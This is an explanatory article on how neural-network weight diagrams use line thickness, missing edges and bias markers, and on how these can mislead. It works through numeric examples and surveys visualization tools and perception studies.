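# Reading a neural network from its edges: line thickness, biases and pruned connections

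## What do the lines and circles in a network diagram stand for?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might contain. It consists of many small units called neurons, each of which combines several numbers into one and passes the result on. Training sets the network's weights and biases, the constants that determine how each neuron combines its inputs. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce it. After training, these constants normally stay fixed, and they contain what the network has learned.

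A neural network is usually drawn as a graph in which circles, or nodes, stand for the inputs and neurons, and lines, or edges, stand for the connections between them, usually with one weight per line. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, surveyed the tools that draw networks and found that many use this format, with colour or line thickness showing the size and sign of each weight. TensorFlow Playground, a browser toy described by Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, uses line width for a weight's absolute size and colour for its sign. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, offer line thickness as a guide to "which connections carry the most influence". Whether thickness is a good guide depends on what a neuron does with its weights.

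### One neuron

A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function:

output = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the signals, w₁ to wₙ are the weights on the edges that carry them, and b is the bias, which is the total when every signal is zero. In the terms of *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

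The activation function f transforms the total nonlinearly. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Two choices of f are common. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which changes negative totals to 0 and leaves positive ones alone.

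Both functions have regions where the output hardly responds to the inputs, which is called saturation. The logistic function is steepest at zero. Raising the total from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 6 to 7 lifts the output only from 0.998 to 0.999. ReLU is flat only below zero, where its output does not change at all. D2L's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, attributes much of ReLU's success inside networks to this difference, since training follows slopes and a logistic neuron whose total is far from zero in either direction has almost no slope to follow. The logistic function is still common at the output, where a number between 0 and 1 can serve as a probability.

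The online text *Neural Networks* describes a layer whose first neuron has the weights 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0 and the bias 0.1. If the four inputs are 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5, the products are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 1.5, and adding them to the bias gives 1.6. ReLU returns 1.6, whereas the logistic function would return 0.83. The third input is the largest, but it doesn't affect the result because its weight is zero.

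### The same layer as a table and as a drawing

Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a layer. Their weights fit into a table, the weight matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This is the whole layer from the example, with the biases underneath:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
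| bias | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The inputs above give the totals 1.6, −0.75 and 2.05, and after ReLU the outputs 1.6, 0 and 2.05. Turning the table into a drawing takes one line for every nonzero weight, here a heavy line for a weight of size 1.0 and a light one for 0.5:

```
x1 ━━ +1.0 ━━ h1     x2 ━━ +1.0 ━━ h2     x1 ━━ −1.0 ━━ h3
x2 ── +0.5 ── h1     x3 ── +0.5 ── h2     x3 ━━ +1.0 ━━ h3
x4 ━━ +1.0 ━━ h1     x4 ── −0.5 ── h2     x4 ── +0.5 ── h3
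```

A proper diagram would merge the repeated names, so that x₁ becomes one circle with two lines leaving it. The twelve weights have become nine lines, and the biases are missing, as they are from any drawing unless someone adds them.

For a layer this small, the drawing is easier to take in than the table. But a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons can have a million edges, and drawing them produces a tangle that Hohman and colleagues call a "hairball". A line can also stand for more than one number. In the image-recognition network that Olah and colleagues study, the edge between two neurons can stand for a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image.

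### Weight, contribution and effect

A line's thickness could represent at least three things, which people easily confuse. The weight is the constant that multiplies the signal arriving along the edge. The contribution is the weight times that signal for one particular input. The effect is the change in the network's output when somebody alters or removes the edge, and measuring it requires an experiment, or at least a second calculation.

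Suppose a network consists of a single ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights 3 and 1, and bias −5. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, the total is 3 + 5 − 5 = 3, so the output is 3. Removing either edge lowers the total to zero or below, so the output becomes 0. On the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 6, the output is 1, and only the second edge contributes to it.

| | Edge from x₁ | Edge from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
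| Contribution at (1, 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Effect of removal at (1, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution at (0, 6) | 0 | 6 |
| Effect of removal at (0, 6) | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 5), the first edge has the larger weight, the second makes the larger contribution, and their effects are equal. The effects add up to 6, twice the output, because removing either edge loses all of it. It therefore makes little sense to divide the output between the two edges.

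A drawing of weights applies to every input because the weights are fixed, but contributions change with the input, so a drawing of them applies to only one. Each of the "attribution graphs" in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), for example, describes a language model's computation on a single chosen prompt. Effects also vary with the input, but they can be averaged over many inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights in four small language models to zero and compared the predictions before and after, at every position in a body of text. The changes in average prediction error ranged over four orders of magnitude, from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, though measurements at the bottom of that range are mostly noise.

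"Removing" an edge can mean replacing its signal with zero or with its average, and both are valid. In the two-input neuron, suppose x₂ averages 4 over the data. Replacing its signal of 5 with 4 lowers the output by 1, whereas replacing it with zero lowered the output by 3. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a simulated visual system whose wiring follows a map of real nerve connections, measured how much this choice matters for a quick, slope-based estimate of each connection's effect. When the researchers replaced signals with their averages, an estimate designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the observed effects (1 would mean an identical order). An estimate designed for zeroing had a correlation of only 0.126. Both estimates ranked the most important connections high, so the mismatch affected the estimated sizes of the effects more than the identification of the most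 important connections.

Estimates of this kind are popular because measuring the effects directly requires a new run of the network for every edge. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which draws graphs of a language model's computation over whole turns of a conversation, checked its estimated edges with 36,000 interventions and found substantial agreement. This is decent evidence for the edges it tested, which were the 40 heaviest between layers in each graph, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates hold for lighter edges.

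### Why an edge may be missing

A blank space between two circles is as ambiguous as a line. In the layer above, the drawing has no line from x₃ to h₁ because the weight is exactly zero, so x₃ contributes nothing to h₁ on any input.

An illustrator might also hide every edge whose weight is smaller than, say, 0.6. This drawing threshold leaves five of the nine lines. The four hidden weights remain in the network, so it still returns 1.6, 0 and 2.05, but a reader who works from the visible lines and the biases will get 2.1, 0 and 1.3. People studying large networks normally do something similar. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) generally look at the largest weights. They admit that this leaves a long tail of small ones and say they don't know how much that tail matters.

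An engineer might instead prune the same four edges, deleting them from the network itself. The drawing with five lines would look the same, but it would now be correct, because the pruned network does return 2.1, 0 and 1.3. However, this is a different network from the one that was trained. Evidence about what it computes applies to the original only if the two behave alike, which someone has to check.

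In a single figure, some missing lines can stand for weights of zero and others for real connections that were left out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) define an edge as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned the model further by freezing unneeded nodes at their average values, which left a small circuit of nodes and edges that can still do the task. Their circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so the drawing omits 32 real connections that this task doesn't need. The researchers also left out whole layers that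 they judged irrelevant. Most of the blank space around the circuit does stand for weights of zero, but readers can't tell that from the figure alone.

### What it would take to show what a network learned

People make such drawings in the hope that much of a network is clutter, and that a picture of only the edges that matter will show what the network has learned. Whether it does depends on how strictly one defines "show".

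Thick lines in a diagram don't show that a network has learned its task. Smilkov and colleagues print a Playground network with thick edges that completely failed to sort its data because they had set training to its maximum speed. A viewer's sense of insight is also weak evidence that they have understood the network. In Sharma and Rawassizadeh's user study, over 70% of 31 graduate students reported that the visualizations substantially increased their perception of transparency, but the students explored the tools freely, and the study did not set out to measure how well they performed on specific tasks.

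A more useful test is what a reader can do with the picture. The reader might be able to name the inputs the network uses, or state the rule it computes, or predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried yet. These are different abilities, and a toy example is enough to separate them. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of an online textbook, models the choice of whether to go to a cheese festival with a single neuron. It has three yes-or-no inputs: good weather, company, and public transit nearby. Their weights are 6, 2 and 2, which the chapter presents as the importance of each input, and the output is "go" if the weighted sum exceeds 5. (A threshold of 5 is the same thing as a bias of −5.)

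With these numbers, company and transit never change the outcome, because together they add up to only 4, while good weather alone contributes 6. A drawing without their two edges still shows the one input that matters and gives the rule "go if the weather is good", which is correct in all eight possible cases. If the threshold drops to 3 and the weights stay the same, company and transit together are enough to make the person go in bad weather. The drawing with one line then omits two relevant inputs, and its rule is wrong in one of the eight cases. Restoring the two thin lines shows all the relevant inputs, but a reader still can't work out the rule without knowing the threshold.

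The least demanding standard for an explanation is that it name the inputs behind a decision, and much work on explanation stops there. Hohman and colleagues cite one definition of an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision on a given example. Olah and colleagues also want the rule that the network applies to its inputs. They argue that one can read an algorithm off the weights of neurons that detect curves in images. To support this, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and it closely mimicked the original detectors. They also propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change.

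Prediction is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident, at least when the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that tests the supposed rule. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. According to their circuit, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over everything it has read so far, so a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model closes one bracket too few. They tried this on the complete model, with all its pruned parts restored, and it made the predicted mistake. Ordinary dense models of similar ability, for which no circuit had been drawn, made the same mistake.

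## How are weights turned into line thickness?

The Hinton diagram of the 1980s, one of the earliest ways of drawing weights, uses squares instead of lines. In the format described in *Preliminary Research*, an undated survey of network-drawing software, every node has its own panel, and each square in the panel stands for one weight. The square's area is proportional to the weight's absolute value, and the square is white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative. Weights from the inputs are at the bottom of the panel, weights to or from hidden nodes (the ones between inputs and outputs) are in the middle, and weights to the output are at the top.

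The survey raises two objections to the squares. They are separate from the wiring, so it's hard to see how the nodes work together. People also judge areas less accurately than lengths, and a weight four times as large as another gets a square only twice as wide.

### The bond diagram

*Neural Network Visualization* (Wejchert and Tesauro, 1989) put the weights back into the layout of the network. In its "bond diagram", each node is a circle, and triangles point from it toward the nodes it connects to. A triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its color shows the sign, with red for positive and blue for negative. The circle's area shows the node's threshold, which is its bias with the sign reversed. The triangles can also show how fast each weight is changing, and Wejchert and Tesauro used animations to watch small networks learn.

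One network learned the majority function, which returns 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. Its weights started small and random and ended positive and almost equal, and the trained network has a large disc at its output. A reader can get the rule from this picture because equal weights make the output depend only on how many inputs are on, and the threshold sets the number required. With five inputs and weights of 2, for example, any threshold between 4 and 6 gives a majority vote.

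The symmetry function is harder because the network has to recognise whether a row of on-or-off inputs reads the same in both directions. When Wejchert and Tesauro used only patterns that were perfectly symmetric or perfectly anti-symmetric, the network needed just two inputs, since any mirror-image pair gives the answer. For arbitrary patterns, they used six inputs and two hidden nodes. In their bond diagram, the outermost mirror-image pair had the largest weights and the other pairs had successively smaller ones, but the order of the pairs depended on the random starting weights.

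Such a hierarchy lets a hidden node distinguish every asymmetric pattern from the symmetric ones. Suppose the node gives the two inputs in each pair weights of equal size and opposite sign, so that a symmetric pattern always adds up to zero. If all three pairs had weights of the same size, a mismatch in one pair could cancel a mismatch in another, and some asymmetric patterns would add up to zero too. With sizes 4, 2 and 1, no combination of mismatches cancels. The relative lengths of the triangles therefore show part of the solution, which a diagram of the same network with uniform lines would leave out.

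In the animations, training also seemed to settle the signs of the weights into the hidden nodes early and adjust their relative sizes later. When a network failed to learn symmetry, one hidden node usually had the wrong signs, and training could not correct them. Wejchert and Tesauro give no counts of successful and failed runs, so this is an observation rather than a measured result.

Long triangles take up a lot of space, and later programs mostly varied the thickness of the lines instead. Holten (2011) describes width as the common way to show edge weight in all kinds of graphs. *Preliminary Research* rates one such program, EasyNN, as the best of those it covers, but says thickness can show only a narrow range of values because thick lines soon cover one another.

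### The neural interpretation diagram and its width rule

In 1999, the ecologists Özesmi and Özesmi used line thickness and shading in a study of animal habitats, and their format became known as the neural interpretation diagram. The standard software for drawing it is NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, whose drawing function is plotnet. According to the function's manual page, *Plot a neural network model*, positive weights are black by default, negative weights are grey, and thicker lines mean larger weights. Each layer is a column, with the inputs first and the outputs last. The source code spaces the nodes evenly within a column, so their height on the page doesn't depend on the weights.

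The manual describes thickness as proportional to the relative size of each weight, but the code uses a different rule. It takes the absolute values of all the weights, biases included, and stretches them linearly to fill a fixed range, which is 1 to 7 by default:

width = 1 + 6 × (|w| − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

"Smallest" and "largest" refer to the absolute values in the whole network. The manual includes an example with two inputs (I1, I2), two hidden nodes (H1, H2), one output (O1) and two bias nodes (B1, B2). The absolute values run from 0.11 to 13.12, so the weight of 1.49 gets a width of 1 + 6 × 1.38 / 13.01, or 1.64. The last column of the table gives the widths the same formula would produce if it ignored the biases.

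| Edge | Weight | Width in plotnet | Width without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to H1 | 13.12 | 7.00 | – |
| I1 to H1 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 7.00 |
| I2 to H1 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| B1 to H2 | −0.11 | 1.00 | – |
| I1 to H2 | −0.19 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| I2 to H2 | −0.16 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| B2 to O1 | 0.56 | 1.21 | – |
| H1 to O1 | −0.52 | 1.19 | 2.62 |
| H2 to O1 | 0.81 | 1.32 | 3.93 |

The smallest weight still gets a line of width 1, even if it is exactly zero. If the network comes from a pruning routine that plotnet recognises, plotnet instead omits the lines for zero weights, or dashes them on request. In the earlier four-input example, the edge from x₃ to h₁ has a weight of zero, but plotnet's rule would make it a thin line in black, the colour for positive weights.

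The table also shows how one very large weight makes all the others look alike. The weight from I1 to H1 is more than nine times the weight from I2 to H1, but its line is only 1.6 times as wide. The very large weight is a bias. Plotnet has an option to hide biases, but using it doesn't help because the code still includes them in the range it uses to compute the widths of the remaining lines.

Line widths in two plots aren't comparable, since each network is drawn on its own scale. Doubling every weight in a network would leave its picture unchanged, although its output could change a great deal.

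Some programs don't set a minimum width. *NeuroVis* (Srisuchinnawong, Homchanthanakul and Manoonpong, 2021), a tool for watching the networks that control robots, multiplies the absolute value of the weight by a constant. A weight of zero then has no thickness, and a weight twice as large gets a line twice as wide. But this rule works no better for very large weights. If the constant gave the weight of 13.12 a width of 7, the weight of 1.49 would get 0.79 and the weight of 0.16 would get 0.09, which is nearly invisible. A minimum width keeps weak edges visible but exaggerates them.

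### How well people read line width

Sterzik, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, measured the smallest difference in line width that people notice. They showed 20 people pairs of lines for a fifth of a second, asked them to click on the wider line, and discarded one person's answers, which looked random. They counted a difference as noticeable if people would pick the wider line three times out of four. The smallest noticeable difference was about 0.7 pixels for lines up to about 7 pixels wide, and about 11% of the width for wider lines.

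If a screen displays plotnet's units as pixels, the default range of 1 to 7 allows about nine distinguishable widths. In the example above, eight of the nine lines have widths between 1.00 and 1.64, a range smaller than one noticeable step. A viewer would see one thick line and eight that look the same, although the largest of those eight weights is more than 13 times the smallest.

Even so, width did better than the alternatives in this study. Sterzik and colleagues derived 23 distinguishable widths between 0.7 and 27.6 pixels, compared with 11 shades of grey and 14 heights of wavy line. They treat these numbers as upper limits. The participants compared two lines on an otherwise empty screen, and most of the 23 widths are too thick for a diagram with many edges.

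In an earlier experiment, reported in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*, Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015) showed 20 students whole graphs, randomly generated with 18 nodes and 25 edges. Each edge had a "strength" from 1 to 5, shown by its width, hue or colour saturation, and a "certainty", shown by its lightness, fuzziness, graininess or transparency. In one task, the students had five seconds to decide whether a graph contained an edge of a given strength. In the other, they had three seconds to decide which of two graphs had the higher average strength. In half of the 5,760 trials, they judged certainty instead of strength.

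Width was the most accurate of the three ways to show strength when students searched for a single edge, 8.8 percent ahead of saturation, but the least accurate when they compared whole graphs, 6 percent behind hue. Thickness therefore seems better suited to finding a network's heaviest connection than to judging whether one network has heavier connections than another. The second attribute could also make widths harder to read. Even when widths were easy to tell apart, students read them 21.7 percent less accurately if the edges varied in fuzziness than if they varied in lightness.

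The search results apply only to the thinnest and thickest lines. In a pilot study, people took two to three times as long to find an edge of medium strength, so Guo and colleagues dropped that question from the main experiment. Many of the interesting edges in a network diagram may well be of medium strength.

### When there are too many lines

A graph with 25 edges is also tiny for a neural network. Wejchert and Tesauro's ordinary workstation could animate about 30 weights at a time, while a single layer can have a million. The simplest remedy is to draw only the weights above a threshold. Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, drew networks that read their input one symbol at a time and had to apply two lookup tables in sequence. They compared ordinary networks with networks given extra guidance in training about which symbol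 to attend to at each step. To prevent clutter, they hid every weight smaller than 0.2 in the part that reads the input and 0.17 in the part that writes the answer, which left about the strongest 1% of the weights.

Keeping only 1% of the edges still leaves many to draw. One of the drawn weight matrices connects 512 neurons to 512 neurons, so about 2,600 of its 262,144 edges would pass the threshold. Still, the drawings showed the ordinary networks as a tangle, while the guided ones had a few neurons with many strong connections. Other measurements supported this. In the guided networks, two neurons were enough to identify which table the network was reading, compared with 35 in the ordinary networks.

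The networks in the drawings also relied on their weak connections, however. When Baan and colleagues removed all but the 5% of neurons with the largest weights from the guided networks, accuracy on new combinations of tables fell from 82.3% to 12.4%. Further training raised it to 92.5%, so a small group of strongly connected neurons can evidently learn to do the task alone.

Another remedy is to bundle edges, so that many lines share one path. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for image-recognition networks that groups neurons responding to similar classes of image, then draws connections between the groups. The researchers tried two methods that bundle lines by their geometry. The experts who tested them said the result was somewhat tidier but didn't help their analysis, because lines with similar weights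 didn't end up in the same bundle.

Liu and colleagues therefore bundled connections by weight, using a technique called biclustering. The program finds the strongest connection and collects all others of similar strength. Among these, it looks for a set of sending groups and a set of receiving groups in which every sender connects to every receiver. It draws these connections through one small rectangle between the layers, removes them from its list, and repeats until only weak connections remain. If four senders connect to five receivers, the 20 connections are drawn as nine lines, four into the rectangle and five out. CNNVis hides the weak connections unless the user asks for them.

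A line in CNNVis represents an average over many weights. If half of the weights between two groups are 0.8 and the other half are −0.8, their average is zero, and a strong connection would disappear. To avoid this, the program averages positive and negative weights separately and draws a green curve for the positive average and a red one for the negative. The experts liked the system, but three of the paper's authors were among the experts who helped design it, and the evaluation consisted of case studies without a comparison group.

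Researchers can also show weights without lines. *Visualizing Weights* draws the connection between two neurons in an image-recognition network as a small picture of its grid of weights, next to computer-generated images of what each neuron responds to. For two families of neurons, it arranges the pictures in a table with one family along each side. The pictures show the spatial pattern of each connection, which a single thickness would discard. Another method shows even more at once by compressing all of a neuron's input channels into three and displaying them as red, green and blue. The result gives a quick impression of whether the weights have a spatial structure, but shows little of what the neuron does in the wider network.

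The same article multiplies the weights of successive layers to show how neurons several layers apart affect each other. Some neurons detect boundaries by responding to fine texture on either side of an edge in the image. Earlier neurons that detect fine texture excite these boundary detectors in some contexts and inhibit them in others. These influences again cancel in the multiplied weights, so the neurons seem almost unconnected.

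A heat map, which is a table of coloured cells, has no crossing lines and can fit a million weights into a square 1,000 pixels wide. But its appearance depends on the order of the rows and columns, and following a path from input to output means jumping from one table to the next. Baan and colleagues switched from heat maps to lines because they found the maps of larger layers hard to interpret, though they didn't test this judgement on other readers.

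### Letting the data set the width

The drawings described so far get their line widths from the weights alone. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, objected that this can mislead. A large weight into a hidden node has little effect if the node's connection to the output is weak. An input whose values are always small also needs a large weight to have as much influence as an input whose values are large. Their tool draws the network as it handles data the user selects.

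The main example is a network that decides whether a point in an MRI scan belongs to the brain. It has 11 inputs: the brightness of the point, how sharply the brightness changes there, the brightness of six neighbours, and three coordinates. When the user selects a point near the lower left of the scan, the drawing emphasises position and brightness. For a point inside the brain, it emphasises almost everything except the change in brightness. Because the drawing changes while the weights stay the same, it comes closer to showing contributions.

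The calculation has problems, though. For a selected group of data, the width of an edge depends on its share of everything that reaches the same hidden node. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden node j, and vⱼ is the weight from that node to the output, the share is

|wᵢⱼ × vⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼ × vⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ × vⱼ| + …)

Because vⱼ appears in every term, it cancels, and the formula loses the weight that Tzeng and Ma wanted to take into account. The same simplification occurs in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a biochemistry study that draws its network as a neural interpretation diagram and uses this formula to rank inputs.

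Tzeng and Ma's adjustment for the data is also puzzling. They write that they divide each weight by the average value of its input, but multiplying would fit their argument. A weight of 10 on an input that averages 0.1 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an input that averages 1. Multiplying gives 1 in both cases, but dividing gives 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The mistake may be only in the text, not in the program.

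They checked one of their pictures against the network's performance. In a drawing of the brain network, the lines from brightness and change in brightness were missing because they fell below the drawing threshold. Networks trained without those two inputs had about the same error as networks trained with all inputs. This is reasonable evidence that the drawing showed the inputs the task requires, although the networks trained without the other two could have learned to solve it differently.

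Using the data doesn't reduce the number of lines. Tzeng and Ma also drew a spam filter with 82 inputs, one per word or phrase, and 100 hidden nodes, which makes 8,200 edges between the first two layers. Because that drawing was cluttered, they added a panel that shows only the inputs. More important words, such as "free" and "need", have larger nodes, and the words most common in spam are on the right.

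Thickness and colour can also show different quantities. In NeuroVis, a line's thickness shows the weight, and its colour shows the current contribution, from red for negative to green for positive. The viewer can therefore see when a strong connection is currently contributing nothing, which neither quantity would show alone.

The meaning of a colour varies between these tools. Red marks a positive weight in bond diagrams and in the drawings by Baan and colleagues, but a negative one in EasyNN and CNNVis. Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025), in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*, found a similar lack of conventions in diagrams of how the parts of a network fit together. Those diagrams don't usually show individual weights, but readers in the study couldn't tell whether a precisely drawn detail was supposed to mean anything. Readers of a weight diagram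 have the same problem if the caption doesn't give the width rule, because they can't tell whether a line twice as thick stands for a weight twice as large, or whether a thin line stands for any weight at all.

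## How are biases drawn, and what do they change?

A weight belongs to a line between two nodes, but a bias belongs to a single node, so a drawing has no obvious place for it. Most programs show it by the size of the node, print it as a number, draw it as a line from an extra node, or leave it out.

### Discs, numbers and omissions

In the bond diagram, the area of a disc shows the node's threshold. Wejchert and Tesauro took the large disc at the output of the majority network to mean that the network needs a large threshold to offset the sum of its weights. But *Preliminary Research* points out that biases are hard to compare with weights when the two are drawn as different shapes, and this comparison matters because a node's response depends on whether its weighted inputs exceed its threshold. Area alone also can't show that a threshold is negative, and Wejchert and Tesauro don't mention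 any mark for the sign. EasyNN instead draws the bias as a small bar inside each node, but the bars are legible only if the nodes are fairly large.

A printed number is exact and takes up little space, but the reader has to know the sign convention. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) uses opposite conventions in its drawings of two networks that compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. The numbers in the circles are thresholds in the network designed by hand, where a positive number makes a node harder to turn on, and biases in the trained network, where a positive number makes a node easier to turn on.

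The hand-designed network has five edges. Each of the two inputs connects to a hidden node and to the output with weight 1, and the hidden node connects to the output with weight −2. The hidden node's threshold is 1.5 and the output's is 0.5. If only one input is on, the hidden node stays off, and the output receives 1 and turns on. If both are on, the hidden node turns on too, and the output receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

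The same five edges can compute other functions if only the thresholds change:

| Hidden threshold | Output threshold | The output is on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | exactly one input is on |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | at least one input is on |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | both inputs are on |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | both inputs are on or both are off |

A drawing without thresholds would look the same in all four cases, although the last function is the opposite of "exclusive or". Even so, *Preliminary Research* found three programs that leave out the biases, and plotnet leaves them out for networks built with the popular R function mlp.

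In the trained network, all five weights are negative and both biases are positive, so the hidden and output nodes are on unless something turns them off. The output node has a bias of 6.3 and an edge of weight −4.2 from each input. One active input lowers its total to about 2, which leaves it on, and two lower it to about −2, which turns it off. If neither input is active, the hidden node turns on and turns the output off through an edge of weight −9.4. If the diagram left out the biases, a reader would see five inhibitory edges and no reason for the output to turn on.

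### A bias is a weight on a constant input

Plotnet and an older program called QwikNet draw biases as lines from an extra node. *Preliminary Research* favors this approach because it makes biases easy to compare with weights, and lists the added clutter as its only drawback. The clutter is minor in a large network because a neuron with a thousand inputs has a thousand weights but only one bias.

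The extra node also has an exact mathematical meaning. Suppose a neuron has an additional input, x₀, which always equals 1 and has the weight b. The neuron's total is then

b × 1 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

which is the same as before. Any network with biases therefore gives the same output, on every input, as a network without biases that has one more input fixed at 1. In the table of weights for the four-input layer, the row of biases becomes the row for x₀. Rumelhart and colleagues used this construction to explain how a network learns its biases: the rule that adjusts the weights also works for the weight from a unit that is always on. One constant node could serve the whole network, but plotnet draws a separate one for each layer after the inputs.

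A bias drawn this way has the right sign and the same scale as the weights, but its size can still be hard to interpret because it depends on where zero falls on the input scale. Suppose a neuron takes a temperature in degrees Celsius as input, with a weight of 0.1 and a bias of −2. If the input changes to kelvins, every reading rises by 273.15, and the neuron needs a bias of about −29.3 to give the same output. The disc for the bias would be almost 15 times as large, or its line much thicker, although the neuron computes the same thing.

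*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), a study of attempts to reconstruct training data from a trained network, adjusts biases to avoid retraining. The study required a network trained on photographs whose pixel values had all shifted by a constant. Instead of training a new one, it takes an existing network and subtracts from each bias in the first hidden layer the amount that the shift would have added to the neuron's total.

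### How a bias can make a thick edge useless

A bias can also change how much the other edges matter. The example network in the NeuralNetTools manual, whose line widths appear in the previous section, has a bias of 13.12 on the hidden node H1. The manual doesn't give the activation function or any data for it, so we assume that the hidden nodes use the logistic function and the inputs range from 0 to 1.

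The first input, I1, has an edge of weight 1.49 to H1 and one of weight −0.19 to H2. Plotnet makes the edge to H1 about 1.6 times as wide. To compare their effects, keep the second input at 0, raise I1 from 0 to 1, and follow the change along each path to the output node, O1:

| | Through H1 (weight 1.49) | Through H2 (weight −0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden node's total when I1 = 0 | 13.12 | −0.11 |
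| Hidden node's total when I1 = 1 | 14.61 | −0.30 |
| Hidden node's output when I1 = 0 | 0.99999800 | 0.4725 |
| Hidden node's output when I1 = 1 | 0.99999955 | 0.4256 |
| Change in the hidden node's output | 0.00000155 | −0.0470 |
| Weight from the hidden node to O1 | −0.52 | 0.81 |
| Change in O1's total | −0.0000008 | −0.038 |

The thinner edge has about 47,000 times the effect of the thicker one. The thicker edge, with weight 1.49, raises H1's total by more, but H1 is so saturated that its output hardly changes. The slope of the logistic function is output × (1 − output), which is about 0.25 at H2 and about 0.000002 at H1.

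The bias causes nearly all of this. If it were 0 instead of 13.12, raising I1 would change O1's total by −0.164 through H1, over four times the change through H2. With the bias at 13.12, H1's output is almost exactly 1, so H1 is in practice another constant node, and its edge to O1 adds −0.52 on every input. Deleting H1 and lowering O1's bias from 0.56 to 0.04 would change O1's total by no more than about a millionth for inputs between 0 and 1.

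Besides the biases, a reader needs the input values and the activation function to tell which edge matters more. If I1 rose from −9 to −8, H1 would not be saturated, and the change through H1 would be almost eight times the change through H2. If the hidden nodes used ReLU, raising I1 from 0 to 1 would change O1's total by −0.77 through H1 and not at all through H2, because H2's total would stay negative.

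### Giving the bias its share of the output

Biases also complicate attempts to divide a network's output among its inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output for one example at a time. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's "relevance" among the nodes that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. For an image, this gives each pixel a score, and the scores can be displayed as a heat map. Ideally the scores add up to the output, but part of the output may come from biases, which don't belong to any pixel.

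In a post subtitled "how to blame the bias", part of the LessWrong series *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, Hobson (2022) argues that this can produce misleading scores. If a neuron's output is large almost entirely because of its bias, LRP may scale up tiny contributions from the inputs until they account for the whole output.

Take H1's weights and bias again, but with ReLU as the activation function and both inputs equal to 1. The inputs contribute 1.49 and 0.16, the bias contributes 13.12, and the output is 14.77. LRP could divide it in at least three ways:

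| Treatment of the bias | Score of I1 | Score of I2 | Score of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored when dividing the output | 13.34 | 1.43 | none |
| Spread equally over the inputs | 8.05 | 6.72 | none |
| Given its own share | 1.49 | 0.16 | 13.12 |

All three sets of scores add up to 14.77, but only the last matches what each term contributed. Published papers also use the other two methods. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) applies LRP to brain scans and ignores the biases so that the scores add up to the network's output. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), which scores the words of a text, spreads each bias equally over the neuron's inputs "for convenience".

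Hobson's criticism applies to these versions, but less clearly to the original method. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) divides each input's contribution by a total that includes the bias. In the example, the inputs would get 1.49 and 0.16, and neither would get the remaining 13.12. Bach and colleagues describe this remainder as absorbed by the bias. The scores become inflated only if it is redistributed to the inputs, which they say can be done if necessary.

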